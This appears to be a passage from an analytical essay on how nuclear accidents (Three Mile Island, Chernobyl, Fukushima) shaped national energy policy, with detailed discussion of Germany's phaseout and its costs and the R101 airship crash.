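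The Breakthrough Institute estimates that reactors completed under the new rules took more than two years longer to build and cost about 25 percent more. It argues that the rules tightened in two sudden steps rather than steadily. The first followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and the second, which was bigger, followed the accident. On that account, the first step would have come even without a reactor accident.

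The stricter reviews may have made reactors somewhat safer. Reactors that waited longer for an operating license later had fewer reportable incidents. Benson estimates that a 1 percent longer wait was associated with 0.4 percent fewer incidents a month, which implies about a quarter fewer if the wait doubled. He warns that his data can't show that the longer reviews caused the difference, and these were low-level incidents, not meltdowns.

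The two best-known figures in the study by Eash-Gates and colleagues measure different things, though people often cite the study for the share of costs due to regulation. The first figure, 72 percent, is the share of the cost rise between 1976 and 1987 that came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules increased these costs, but so did poor planning and slow work, and the study does not separate their effects.

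The second figure, about 30 percent, is the share of the containment building's cost increase that the researchers attribute to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. It covers 1976 to 2017, and four-fifths of the increase came after 1987, mostly from a new design with a much thicker steel shell. Direct spending on the containment building was also only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate the effect on the whole plant or in the years just after the accident. It may also understate the effect of regulation, because the researchers counted design changes and new quality programs separately, although safety rules prompted many of them.

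### Plants under construction and new orders

The accident was probably a major cause of the extra cost and delay at reactors that were under construction in 1979. Workers slowed down abruptly the following year, the NRC was demanding changes to half-built plants, and even Koomey and colleagues accept that this raised costs. The 2.8 figure is best treated as an upper limit on the accident's effect on overnight cost, because it also reflects cost increases already under way, the tendency of slow plants to fall into the later group, and the general problems of the early 1980s. The true effect could be much smaller and still amount to billions of dollars. No study has separated the effects of the accident from those of high interest rates well enough to show how many of the 32 abandoned reactors were abandoned because of the accident.

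The accident directly prevented almost no new reactor orders in the first years. Utilities already had too much capacity and had ordered only two reactors in 1978. Without the accident, they would probably have kept canceling plants, perhaps more slowly.

The effect on a later recovery is harder to judge. Growing demand eventually used up much of the surplus, but by then the accident had made a new reactor look like a worse investment. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the start of permanently more intense safety regulation. State commissions also became more likely to stop utilities from recovering their operating costs from customers. A utility considering an order in 1990 could look at Seabrook, which had cost $6 billion, and Shoreham, which never entered regular service, and the accident had contributed to both outcomes.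 But by then the utility could also build a gas plant, and some researchers date the worldwide break in reactor building to Chernobyl instead. Three Mile Island may have prevented some American reactors from being built in the 1990s, but the evidence doesn't support a figure anywhere near 200.

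## Chernobyl and Fukushima: why countries chose differently

Three Mile Island mainly set back nuclear power in one country, the United States. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 and the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 frightened people around the world, but some governments responded by giving up nuclear power and others by adding pumps and generators to their plants. They were reacting to the same accidents, so most of the difference must come from the countries themselves.

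### The two accidents

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Csereklyei (2013) describes the accident in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*. Power fell far too low, and to raise it the operators pulled out nearly all of the reactor's 200 or more control rods, well beyond what the rules allowed. Then the cooling water began to boil. Boiling had ended the surge at SL-1, where water slowed the neutrons. At Chernobyl, graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them, so boiling sped up the reaction. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the graphite ends of the descending rods briefly added to the surge. Explosions destroyed the reactor, and the graphite burned for ten days.

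Soviet engineers had known about the flaw in the rods since 1983 but had not fixed it. They had also left out a proper containment building, which would have doubled the cost. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and in 2005 United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in the first weeks and resettled another 200,000 later.

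The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan lost its outside power in the earthquake of 11 March 2011. The reactors shut down automatically and the diesel generators started, but about an hour later a 14-meter tsunami knocked the generators out. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of 5.7 meters. Its staff had calculated in 2008 that one could exceed 15 meters, but the company put off acting. Without cooling, fuel melted in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions let radioactive gas escape. The release was at most about a third of Chernobyl's. The reactors were licensed and had run for decades, so they had not been rushed into use.

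### What governments did

Italy went furthest after Chernobyl. In November 1987 its citizens voted on three nuclear questions, none of which asked directly whether to close the plants. On one, about 80 percent voted to end the government's power to override local objections to a site. Politicians took the results as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last reactors closed for good in 1990, although none was the same type as Chernobyl's. A later government planned to build new reactors, but about 94 percent voted against the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima.

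Belgium and Switzerland announced exits after Fukushima but were slow to carry them out. The Belgian government reaffirmed a 2003 law limiting reactors to 40 years, then gave the three oldest ten more years. All seven reactors were still in service in 2019. The Swiss government decided in May 2011 not to replace its reactors when they wore out. Swiss voters rejected fixed closing dates in 2016 and approved a ban on new plants in 2017. One Swiss reactor, Mühleberg, closed in December 2019, mainly because its owner no longer thought it worth the investment. Germany, by contrast, shut eight reactors in 2011 and set dates for the rest.

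Other countries kept their reactors and ordered safety upgrades. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to have portable pumps and generators ready for a long loss of power, and to install stronger vents on reactors like those at Fukushima. France added protected diesel generators and a national emergency team. Britain approved two large reactors at Hinkley Point in 2016. China paused approvals of new plants for about a year and a half. It had 13 reactors at the start of 2011 and more than 45 by the end of 2019.

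France's commitment to nuclear power did waver. A 2015 law called for cutting the nuclear share of electricity from about three-quarters to half by 2025, but in 2019 parliament moved the date to 2035.

### Japan without its reactors

Japan's reactors shut down without a law requiring it. They have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the Fukushima accident the utilities could not get permission to restart them. By May 2012 all of them were off. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015. That gap of nearly two years was about as long as NASA's stand-down after Apollo 1, but most reactors stayed off much longer.

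Japan's old safety agency had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which gave the ministry a double role like that of the American Atomic Energy Commission. In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new regulator's standards took effect the following July, and existing reactors had to meet tougher requirements for earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power before they could restart. Courts also stopped some reactors that the regulator had approved. By the end of 2019 nine reactors had restarted, and utilities had decided to retire 21 of the 54 that Japan had before the accident.

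Official policy changed less. In 2012, a government led by the Democratic Party proposed ending nuclear power during the 2030s. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had long supported nuclear power, won the election that December and adopted a pro-nuclear plan in April 2014. Kim (2017) concludes that the accident had only a limited effect on policy and that anti-nuclear activists failed to bring about electoral change.

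Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues report in *Comparing electricity transitions* that Japan's 2010 plan called for 14 more reactors and 537 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity in 2030. After the accident, Japan cut that target to between 213 and 234 terawatt-hours, and Germany cut its own from 84 to zero. Although Japan kept nuclear power and Germany abandoned it, Japan gave up more than three times as much planned output.

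Japan replaced most of the missing electricity by burning imported gas, coal and oil. The trade ministry put the extra fuel cost at about 3.6 trillion yen in fiscal 2013. Between fiscal 2010 and 2014, electricity prices rose by about 25 percent for households and nearly 40 percent for industry. High oil prices and a falling yen contributed to these increases, along with the shutdown.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities, which held about 28 percent of Japan's population. People used less electricity, including for heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that campaigns to save electricity also raised deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

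The Japanese government has attributed one death, from lung cancer, to radiation from the accident. Neidell and colleagues used a figure of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, but Fukushima Prefecture now counts about 2,300 deaths from the hardship that followed the disaster, mostly among old people. Some of the people who died had fled the tsunami, not the radiation. The higher prices may well have killed more people nationwide than the evacuation did, but that depends on whether a statistical estimate for 21 cities holds for the rest of the country. Either way, both responses to the accident killed far more people than the radiation is known to have killed.

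### How much Chernobyl slowed construction

Csereklyei used data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 to test whether accidents reduced the reactor capacity on which construction began each year. She allowed for energy use, for permanent differences between countries, and for the tendency of countries that are already building to keep building. Three Mile Island had no detectable effect worldwide, but Chernobyl had a large one. Her estimate implies that starts were about 56 percent lower, or 42 percent lower if one allows for a general downward trend. (She gives a figure of 82 percent, but that treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage.)

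The effect seemed to end in China after 1995 and in India after 1999, while in Belgium, Canada and Germany it lasted until the data ended. But to decide how long each accident mattered in each country, she ran 30,504 regressions per country and kept the best fit, which tends to exaggerate effects. Some country results are also implausible, such as one that links a small Swiss reactor accident in 1969 to less building in China decades later.

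Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, looked instead at the number of reactors in operation, in the 34 countries that have ever had one. Their basic equation is

y(i, t) = β × Post(t) + Γ × X(i, t) + γ(i) + ε(i, t)

where y is the number of reactors that country i added in year t, Post is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before, X stands for controls such as income, γ is a fixed effect for each country and ε is the error. The coefficient β measures how much the yearly addition changed. The researchers estimated it separately for the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and the 19 that were not.

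| Change in reactors added per country per year | All countries | Democracies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | −0.30 | −0.70 | 0.01 |
| Allowing for income | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Allowing for each country's own trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

The slowdown in democracies is clear, but the equation attributes everything else that changed around 1986 to Chernobyl. A reactor that opened in 1988 had been under construction for years, so a sudden drop in openings mostly reflects earlier decisions, unless the accident delayed unfinished plants. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) does report longer construction delays in democracies. But American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, and France, which already got about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, had little room for more. Those two countries had 133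 of the 294 reactors in democracies in 1985. Csereklyei's data on construction starts suit the question better and suggest that Chernobyl deepened a decline that had begun around 1977.

Makarin and colleagues also estimate that people lost 318 million years of life to air pollution because of the slowdown, though they warn against taking the number literally. They multiply 0.301 missing reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 reactors, then multiply that by about 816,000 years of life saved per plant. The product is probably too high even if Chernobyl caused the entire slowdown, because the 816,000 figure is based on cleaner air after a whole plant began operating, and many plants have several reactors. IET's *Nuclear clampdown after Chernobyl increased global carbon emissions by 6%* reports a Tony Blair Institute estimate that global carbon emissions would be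 6 percent lower without the slowdown. That estimate also depends on an assumption about how many reactors countries would have built.

A less obvious drawback is that utilities kept old reactors running longer. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to the average elsewhere, and incident records suggest that older reactors have more accidents. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima dated from the 1970s.

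### Who made use of the accident

Makarin and colleagues suspect that fossil-fuel interests helped turn public fear into policy. They matched donations from fossil-fuel companies to votes in the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, especially on close votes. Donations from fossil-fuel companies also rose by about 40 percent relative to those from other firms in the 1986 election cycle, mainly because more companies gave, not because gifts were larger. That increase is only weakly statistically significant.

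The researchers took the three biggest daily newspapers in each state and used ChatGPT to sort articles by their attitude to nuclear power. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it. Doubling the advertising share was associated with roughly a fifth more anti-nuclear articles. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising after Chernobyl, so any influence came through editors who wanted to keep existing advertisers.

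In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began making many more anti-nuclear speeches. MPs sponsored by other unions did not, and the mining-sponsored MPs did not start talking more about health or clean air, so general worry about safety is an unlikely explanation. The miners had just lost a year-long strike against a government that wanted nuclear power partly so that it would depend less on them.

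This evidence fits Birkland's account of focusing events, but it is much weaker support for the claim that fossil-fuel interests caused the slowdown. The American nuclear industry had no new orders left to block, and the British speeches came from an opposition party in a parliament that rarely voted on nuclear matters.

### Why policies differed

Party competition could explain some of the difference. *Crisis and Essence of Choice* (Chien, 2014) attributes the reactions of Germany, France, Spain, Sweden, Italy and Switzerland to Fukushima to elections, past experience and political institutions. Germany's conservatives had reason to fear losing votes, and possible coalitions, over nuclear power. But an anti-nuclear party can win seats without getting the policy it wants. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) found that Swedes in areas with more Chernobyl fallout were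 more likely to vote for the Greens, who entered parliament in 1988. Sweden had once planned to close all twelve of its power reactors by 2010, but ten were still running that year. In Japan, voters returned the pro-nuclear party to power 21 months after Fukushima.

Anti-nuclear movements had also been stronger in some countries. Germany's went back to the 1970s, and 52 percent of Germans already wanted less nuclear power in a European survey published in 2010 (cited in RANE's *Nuclear Power in Europe After Fukushima*, 2011). *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, a comparison of 12 democracies, suggests that accidents are more likely to change policy when opponents mobilize intensely.

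Japan is again the awkward case, because national policy returned to nuclear power despite public opposition. According to Cherp and colleagues, local protests had prevented more than half of its planned reactors, and East-West Center's *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster Sparks Renewed Activism* (2012) describes a revival of citizen action after the accident. The protesters may have had more influence on individual reactors than on national policy, because local officials and judges could delay restarts.

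A country that imports its fuel has more to lose by closing reactors. This helps explain why Japan wanted to restart its reactors, and why Ukraine, which depended heavily on Russian energy, kept the other reactors at Chernobyl running until 2000. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown, Why Is the Ukrainian Government Pushing* reports that Ukraine later began extending the lives of its old reactors. But dependence on imported fuel doesn't explain Italy's choice. In 1973 France and Italy had similar levels of oil dependence, at 69 and 75 percent respectively, yet only France built a large nuclear fleet. Belgium also had little fuel of its own and got about half its electricity from reactors, but it chose to phase out nuclear power.

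Press freedom explains even less. Britain and the United States have a free press, and both kept their reactors. Across 90 countries, governments with open media were more likely to change their nuclear programs after Fukushima, but governments more accountable to their citizens were less likely to, even though the two usually go together. Press freedom also did not predict how far public opinion moved. Opinion shifted more in countries closer to Japan and in those with reactors under construction.

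The strength of a country's nuclear industry before the accident explains its choice better. Cherp and colleagues compare Germany and Japan from 1970 onward, since both built reactors after the oil crises and had similar economies. The two countries used about the same amount of electricity in 1970, but by 2010 Japan used almost 80 percent more than Germany. Japan had hardly any coal of its own and added 15 reactors in the 1990s, while Germany, with flat demand and plenty of coal, added none. German reactor manufacturers moved into other work, and by 2002 the utilities were defending old plants almost alone against a coalition that included a party with close ties to coal. The researchers deliberately left public opinion and social movements out of their framework, so the comparison can't show that these mattered less.

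*Same events, different trajectories*, by Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about France, Britain, Germany and Italy from 266 documents and two expert workshops. They argue that an accident destroys an already weak industry but does little to a strong one. Reactors never supplied more than 4.6 percent of Italy's electricity, so the country could close them without much disruption. In France the state owned the main companies, controlled nuclear policy and presented Chernobyl as a Soviet failure. New technologies tend to start like Italy's nuclear industry, with few plants and few workers or customers to defend them when something goes wrong.

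The argument is partly circular, because it is easy to call an industry strong after it has survived. With 21 factors and only four countries, Dei and colleagues could explain almost any result. They count Britain's industry as a survivor, but its main nuclear company nearly went bankrupt in 2002 and needed a rescue that cost taxpayers more than £10 billion. Britain also began building only one power reactor between Chernobyl and 2018. Dei and colleagues add that referendums and other kinds of direct democracy made Italy and Germany more vulnerable to public fear. But Germany made its decision in parliament, and Swiss voters, who have more direct power than Italians or Germans, refused to close their reactors early. In 1978, before any of the three famous accidents, Austrians voted against opening a finished nuclear plant.

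Germany and Belgium had exit laws before Fukushima, and Italy had no reactors left to close. In these countries the accident mostly confirmed or sped up an earlier decision, or prevented its reversal. In Switzerland, by contrast, voters in the canton of Bern narrowly backed a new reactor at Mühleberg in February 2011, but the federal government abandoned new reactors three months later. Switzerland and Japan are the clearest cases of Fukushima changing a country's course, and in both, much of the loss was in planned reactors that nobody had started to build.

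## Germany's nuclear phaseout

A decade before the Fukushima accident, a German government had already settled on a nuclear phaseout, a legal decision to close all the country's reactors by set dates, with the last closing by about 2022. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, 12 years after the accident. Because the plan came first, the phaseout is not a clear case of a distant accident ending a technology.

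### Three decisions in eleven years

Commercial reactor building started in Germany in 1967 with support from both left and right, but the power companies were less keen. In *Fukushima and the Lessons of History*, the historian Uekoetter (2012) describes how the government pushed them into buying expensive plants of uncertain value, while a brown-coal lobby inside the utility RWE worked against nuclear power. Uekoetter also doubts that a choice based on safety would have led to the same reactors. The usual water-cooled design came from submarine reactors, and experts did not recognize until 1966 that a meltdown could break through the containment. By then building programs were gathering speed, so the industry added emergency cooling instead of reconsidering other designs.

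Local people began objecting to nuclear plants before they knew much about meltdowns. At Wyhl, in the southwest, winegrowers feared in the 1970s that steam from the cooling towers would change the climate over their vines. Safety became the main issue as protesters learned more. They stopped the Wyhl plant and a reprocessing plant at Gorleben, and elsewhere they fought each step of the licensing. The Green Party, founded in 1980, opposed nuclear power from the start, and the Social Democrats (SPD) turned against it after Chernobyl. The conservative Christian Democrats (CDU) still supported nuclear power and governed from 1982 to 1998, but no new German reactor opened after 1989.

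The utilities minded less than one might expect when protesters blocked nuclear plants. They had planned for far more electricity than Germans turned out to need, so blocking a plant often saved its owner from a bad investment.

A coalition of the SPD and the Greens took office in 1998 and banned new reactors. It negotiated a nuclear exit with the utilities in 2000, and the agreement became law in 2002. In late 2010, a coalition of the CDU and the Free Democrats under Angela Merkel let existing reactors run longer but kept the ban on new ones, so nuclear power was still due to end, but at a later date.

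On 15 March 2011, four days after the earthquake in Japan, Merkel's government took eight reactors offline. About 250,000 people joined protests in the weeks after the accident. On 30 June parliament voted to close the last reactor by 2022, with 513 of 600 votes in favor. Most of the votes against came from the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit.

| Decision | Parties in government | Last closure expected |
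|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 2000, law of 2002 | SPD and Greens | about 2022 |
| Extension of late 2010 | CDU and Free Democrats | 2030s |
| Law of 2011 | CDU and Free Democrats | end of 2022 |

How much operating time the reactors lost because of the accident therefore depends on which earlier law is used for comparison. Compared with the 2002 law, the accident hardly changed the final shutdown date, though eight reactors stopped at once and some of them could have run for several more years. The newest reactors lost a decade or more compared with the 2010 extension. That extension had been law for only a few months, and an SPD and Green government might well have repealed it. But a later government might have extended the reactors' lives again, especially when Russian gas supplies failed in 2022.

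Uekoetter says Fukushima accelerated a decline that had lasted more than three decades, but accepts that Merkel would not have changed her mind without it. Her change of mind may have mattered more than the closure dates, because the 2011 law was the first nuclear policy in a generation with support across the political spectrum, and the exit no longer depended on who won the next election. During the 2022 gas crisis, the government postponed the last closures by only three and a half months.

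### Estimating the cost

The best-known estimate comes from the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, whose 2019 paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They needed to know how each power plant would have run in the same hours, with the same weather and fuel prices, if those reactors had stayed open. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because coal became cheaper than gas and German renewable capacity more than doubled over the same period.

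To find out, they trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The model predicts how hard a plant runs in a given hour from electricity demand, local weather, the plant's fuel costs and type, and which other plants are available. It treats each border crossing as a power plant, with positive output when Germany imports and negative output when it exports. Hourly records for individual plants began only in 2015, so the economists trained the model on data from 2015 to 2017 and used it to predict the whole period from 2010.

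They ran it twice. The effect of the closures on plant i in hour t is

f(D(t), x(i, t)) − f(D(t) − N(t), x(i, t))

where f is the predicted output, D is the demand left over after wind, solar and other renewables, N is what the closed reactors would have supplied, and x stands for all the other inputs. The first term is Germany as it was. In the second, the other plants have less demand to meet because the closed reactors are still running, at an assumed 80 percent of capacity on average.

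The economists tested the model on data they had held back from training. It explained 61 percent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 percent in their yearly averages, which is good enough for a yearly total. But the test covers only 2015 to 2017, and the economists have to assume that plants responded to prices and demand in the same way in 2011.

The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours, extra net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Most of the rest probably came from lignite, a soft brown coal that emits even more carbon dioxide. Wholesale prices rose by about 4 percent. The reactors' owners lost $1.6 billion a year in nuclear profits, but their coal and gas plants earned more. Jarvis and colleagues suggest this reduced the owners' opposition to the phaseout.

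To estimate the health effects, the economists multiplied each plant's extra output by its recorded emissions of sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles. They applied published estimates of the harm such emissions do at nearby sites. They estimated more than 1,100 extra deaths a year and valued each at $7.9 million.

| Yearly cost in the 2019 paper | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
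| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per ton of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs, including imports | 1.6 |
| Lower risk from accidents and waste | −0.2 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 12.2 |

Over 70 percent of the total is thus the monetary value assigned to deaths, and the number of deaths is uncertain. Jarvis and colleagues checked their estimate with a second method, using readings from pollution monitors near the plants, and got $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths a year. They call the two results remarkably consistent, although the first is twice the second. They have a fair reason to prefer the higher one, since the second method counted only people living within 20 kilometers of a plant, and the pollution travels much farther.

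The published version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), gives a lower figure of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The change of currency explains little of the drop, because $12.2 billion was about €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates. The newer version uses data up to 2019 and allows for faster investment in renewables (Deschenes, 2022, *Out of phase*). German power companies burned much less coal in 2018 and 2019, which would lower the yearly average.

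The range may also reflect different values placed on a life. In the working paper, a value of $3 million per death cut the total to $6.4 billion. Combining that value with the death count from the monitors would bring it to about $5 billion. The economists could therefore have reached the lower figures without greatly changing what they believed about the power plants.

### Replies to the estimate

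If Germany had kept its reactors running, the same wind and solar farms would have displaced coal. The figures that defenders of the exit can cite therefore don't rebut the estimate. Wind and solar grew by more than nuclear power shrank, coal plants produced about as much in 2017 as in 2010, and the country's net electricity exports rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours a year.

The reply is stronger if the phaseout itself caused some of the growth in renewables. After the 2011 decision, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent, a difference of about 30 terawatt-hours a year. When Jarvis and colleagues attributed all of that increase to the phaseout, their estimate of its yearly cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

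Estimates vary much more with assumptions about what replaced the reactors. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, put the total since 2011 at 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of carbon dioxide. At the rate in the 2019 working paper, the phaseout would already have caused about 7,500 deaths by the end of 2017. WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 19,200 deaths and 730 million tons by 2023 in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*. It assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost electricity, compared with at most about two-thirds in the working paper. That alone makes WePlanet's figure hard to believe, and the figure becomes less plausible as Germany burns less coal.

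Another objection is that the climate part of the cost may be too high. German power plants need permits for their carbon dioxide under a European Union system that limits total emissions. If German coal plants used more permits, other companies may have had to emit less, so some of the extra 36 million tons a year may not have added to Europe's emissions.

Germany's official reasons for the exit are accidents and waste. In the German Environment Ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026), Schneider, a Social Democrat, says the phaseout made Germany much safer. He also objects to the cost of new reactors, but that has little bearing on closing existing ones. Even after the exit, Germany still has to store the waste its reactors left behind, and it never built the permanent repository once planned at Gorleben.

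Jarvis and colleagues worked out how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to pay off. At $12 billion a year, the phaseout would cost about $250 billion by 2032. A high estimate of the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion, so the phaseout would break even only if Germany otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale within 21 years. They cite a study that put the chance of such an accident somewhere in the world at 50 percent every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its own risk was about 1 percent at most over the period.

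At €3 billion a year, the bottom of the 2022 range, the required chance falls to around 9 percent, still far above the likely risk. A meltdown in densely populated Germany could cost more than Fukushima did, but it would have to cost about nine times as much to make up the difference.

Many Germans may have wanted to live without reactors. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent supported the exit. Spread over the population, the 2019 estimate comes to about $150 per person a year, and the bottom of the 2022 range to about €36. People pay sums like that for peace of mind, and Germans knowingly paid €26 billion in 2017 for the wider shift to renewable energy. Deschenes suspects, probably rightly, that the exit was popular partly because people lacked information, since a nuclear accident is easy to picture and nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. The survey did not mention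 extra deaths from coal, so it is weak evidence that people would accept them.

### What a reversal would take

In principle, parliament could reverse the phaseout with an ordinary majority, as it reversed the extension in 2011. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers wrote to the government asking for the phaseout to be reversed. According to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), they want the government to halt the dismantling, amend the Atomic Energy Act, simplify the new permits and environmental reviews that each plant would need, and give investors a reason to invest.

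Dismantling is the most urgent of these. Demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025, according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026). Serrao found workers taking apart the Emsland plant, one of the last three to close (*Can Germany restart its nuclear program?*, 2026).

Supporters of a restart disagree about how many reactors could return. The industry association KernD says up to six could run again within a few years, at €1 billion to €3 billion each (World Nuclear News, *German nuclear association calls for restart of reactors*). A report by the Radiant Energy Group and a German pro-nuclear association puts the number at up to 14, including plants where dismantling is further along. It argues that investors would pay for this without subsidies if the law allowed it. Its timetable assumes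 that dismantling stops and preparations begin in January 2027, but the government has no plan to do either.

The owners do not want to restart their reactors. RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, told analysts in November 2024 that it was easier to revive the mothballed reactor at Three Mile Island than Germany's decommissioned ones, S&P Global reported. Even the former managers concede that operators have no interest under present rules. CDU members of parliament suggested in a 2025 working paper that a state company could take over the plants if the owners refused, according to Brussels Signal (2025), but the party did not adopt the proposal as policy.

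Any new investor would also have to trust the next few governments to keep supporting nuclear power. Katherina Reiche, the economy and energy minister and a former energy manager, said in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear* that companies doubt a decision in favor of nuclear power would last. Their doubt is reasonable after three decisions in 11 years. It may be the most durable effect of the 2011 reversal, because a new law could restore permits long before companies trusted the policy to last.

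Some German leaders regret the phaseout, but the policy has not changed. Reiche called the exit a "huge mistake" in March 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, also of the CDU, said the same month that he regretted the decision but that it was irreversible. His coalition partner, the SPD, opposes a return, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026). A majority without the SPD would need the far-right AfD, and Merz has ruled out working with it. Both the lack of a parliamentary majority and the state of the plants therefore prevent a return.

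Pressure for nuclear power has grown since then. In late November 2026, an expert council at the think tank R21 called for it to play a larger role, Euronews reported in *Kernenergie* (2026). Spain had planned to close its reactors, partly following Germany's example, but parties that favor nuclear power won its election that month, according to Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026). The German government wants a stake in the nuclear fuel company Urenco because E.ON and RWE no longer need theirs, taz reported in *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026). But the dismantling of Germany's reactors continues, and the operators can meet their obligations to pay for it for at least the next three financial years, according to a government report described in the Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt* (2026).

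## Airships, Concorde and other kinds of transport that ended after an accident

Germany's nuclear exit took more than two decades, with several chances to reverse it, but some kinds of passenger transport have vanished within a few years of a single accident. Most of these already had money trouble, too few customers or a better competitor on the way, so the accident may have been less decisive than the timing suggests.

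### R101

In 1924 Britain began a program to link its empire by airship. The government paid for two huge airships filled with hydrogen, a light, flammable gas (Gratton, 2014, *Flight Testing the Titanic*). A private company built R100, and the Air Ministry's works at Cardington built R101. Airships were a reasonable choice. By the end of 1929 they had carried 239 people across the Atlantic without a failed attempt, while airplanes had completed only 11 of 27 attempts, with 21 deaths.

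R101 came out too heavy. Its five diesel engines weighed about 20 tons, while the R100 team had switched from diesels to gasoline engines weighing half as much. The Cardington works enlarged R101's gasbags to gain lift, but the bags rubbed against the frame and leaked. In July 1930 an inspector, Frederick McWade, warned that he could not recommend renewing the ship's flying permit because of the rubbing. The ministry accepted the airship staff's assurance that padding would be enough. That summer the works also cut the ship in half and inserted a new 45-foot section.

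The captain, Carmichael Irwin, wanted to test the enlarged ship for 24 hours, much of it at high speed, and then have it fully inspected. The test flight on 1 October lasted just under 17 hours, with no run at full speed and no inspection afterward. Leonard Bairstow, a professor checking the design for the ministry, reported the same day that it met the requirements, although the change in loads had surprised him. The ministry, which had also built the ship, issued a certificate of airworthiness on 2 October, before Bairstow and a colleague had written their full report.

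The air minister, Lord Thomson, wanted to fly to India and be back in London for a conference of the empire's governments. Gratton writes that Thomson expected to become viceroy of India. He also writes that engineers' worries grew milder at each level of the hierarchy, so Thomson heard of mild concern at most. The official inquiry concluded that R101 would not have left when it did if not for "reasons of public policy".

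According to the Ashburton Guardian's *The R101 Disaster* (1931), R101 left on the evening of 4 October and flew into worsening weather. Soon after 2 a.m. it dived near Beauvais in France and hit the ground at about 14 miles per hour. Most of those aboard could have survived the impact, but the hydrogen caught fire, and 48 of the 54 died, including Thomson and the ship's designer.

According to The Spectator's *The R101 Report* (1931), the inquiry under Sir John Simon blamed a sudden loss of gas from a forward gasbag together with a strong downdraft. It ruled out a failure of the controls. Lawton (2025) disputes this in *Control Response and Crash of HMA R101*. The inquiry assumed that the fire had broken a cable to the elevators, which pointed the ship up or down, but its experts could not reproduce the steep angle at which the ship hit the ground. Lawton's calculations reproduce that angle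 if the cable broke as R101 pulled out of its first dive. If he is right, the leaking gasbags may have had little to do with the crash. The certificate would still have been premature, because nobody had flown the enlarged ship at full speed or in rough weather.

In his May 1931 *Statement by the Prime Minister*, Ramsay MacDonald told Parliament that airships had neither failed nor clearly succeeded. He proposed to build no new ones but to keep R100 for experiments, at up to £140,000 a year. The government dropped the plan in that summer's financial crisis and sold R100 for scrap. The crash of one ship had ended the program, even though R100 had flown to Canada and back without serious trouble.

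But the program was already in trouble before the crash. Samuel Hoare, a former air minister, said in the same debate that R101's designers had expected it to carry about 60 tons, but it could carry only about 35. Imperial Airways had also opened an airplane route to India in 1929. A funding cut would have left the government's airship experts available for later work, but the crash killed nearly all of the leading ones. Even a government that wanted to continue would have needed years to train replacements.

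### The Hindenburg

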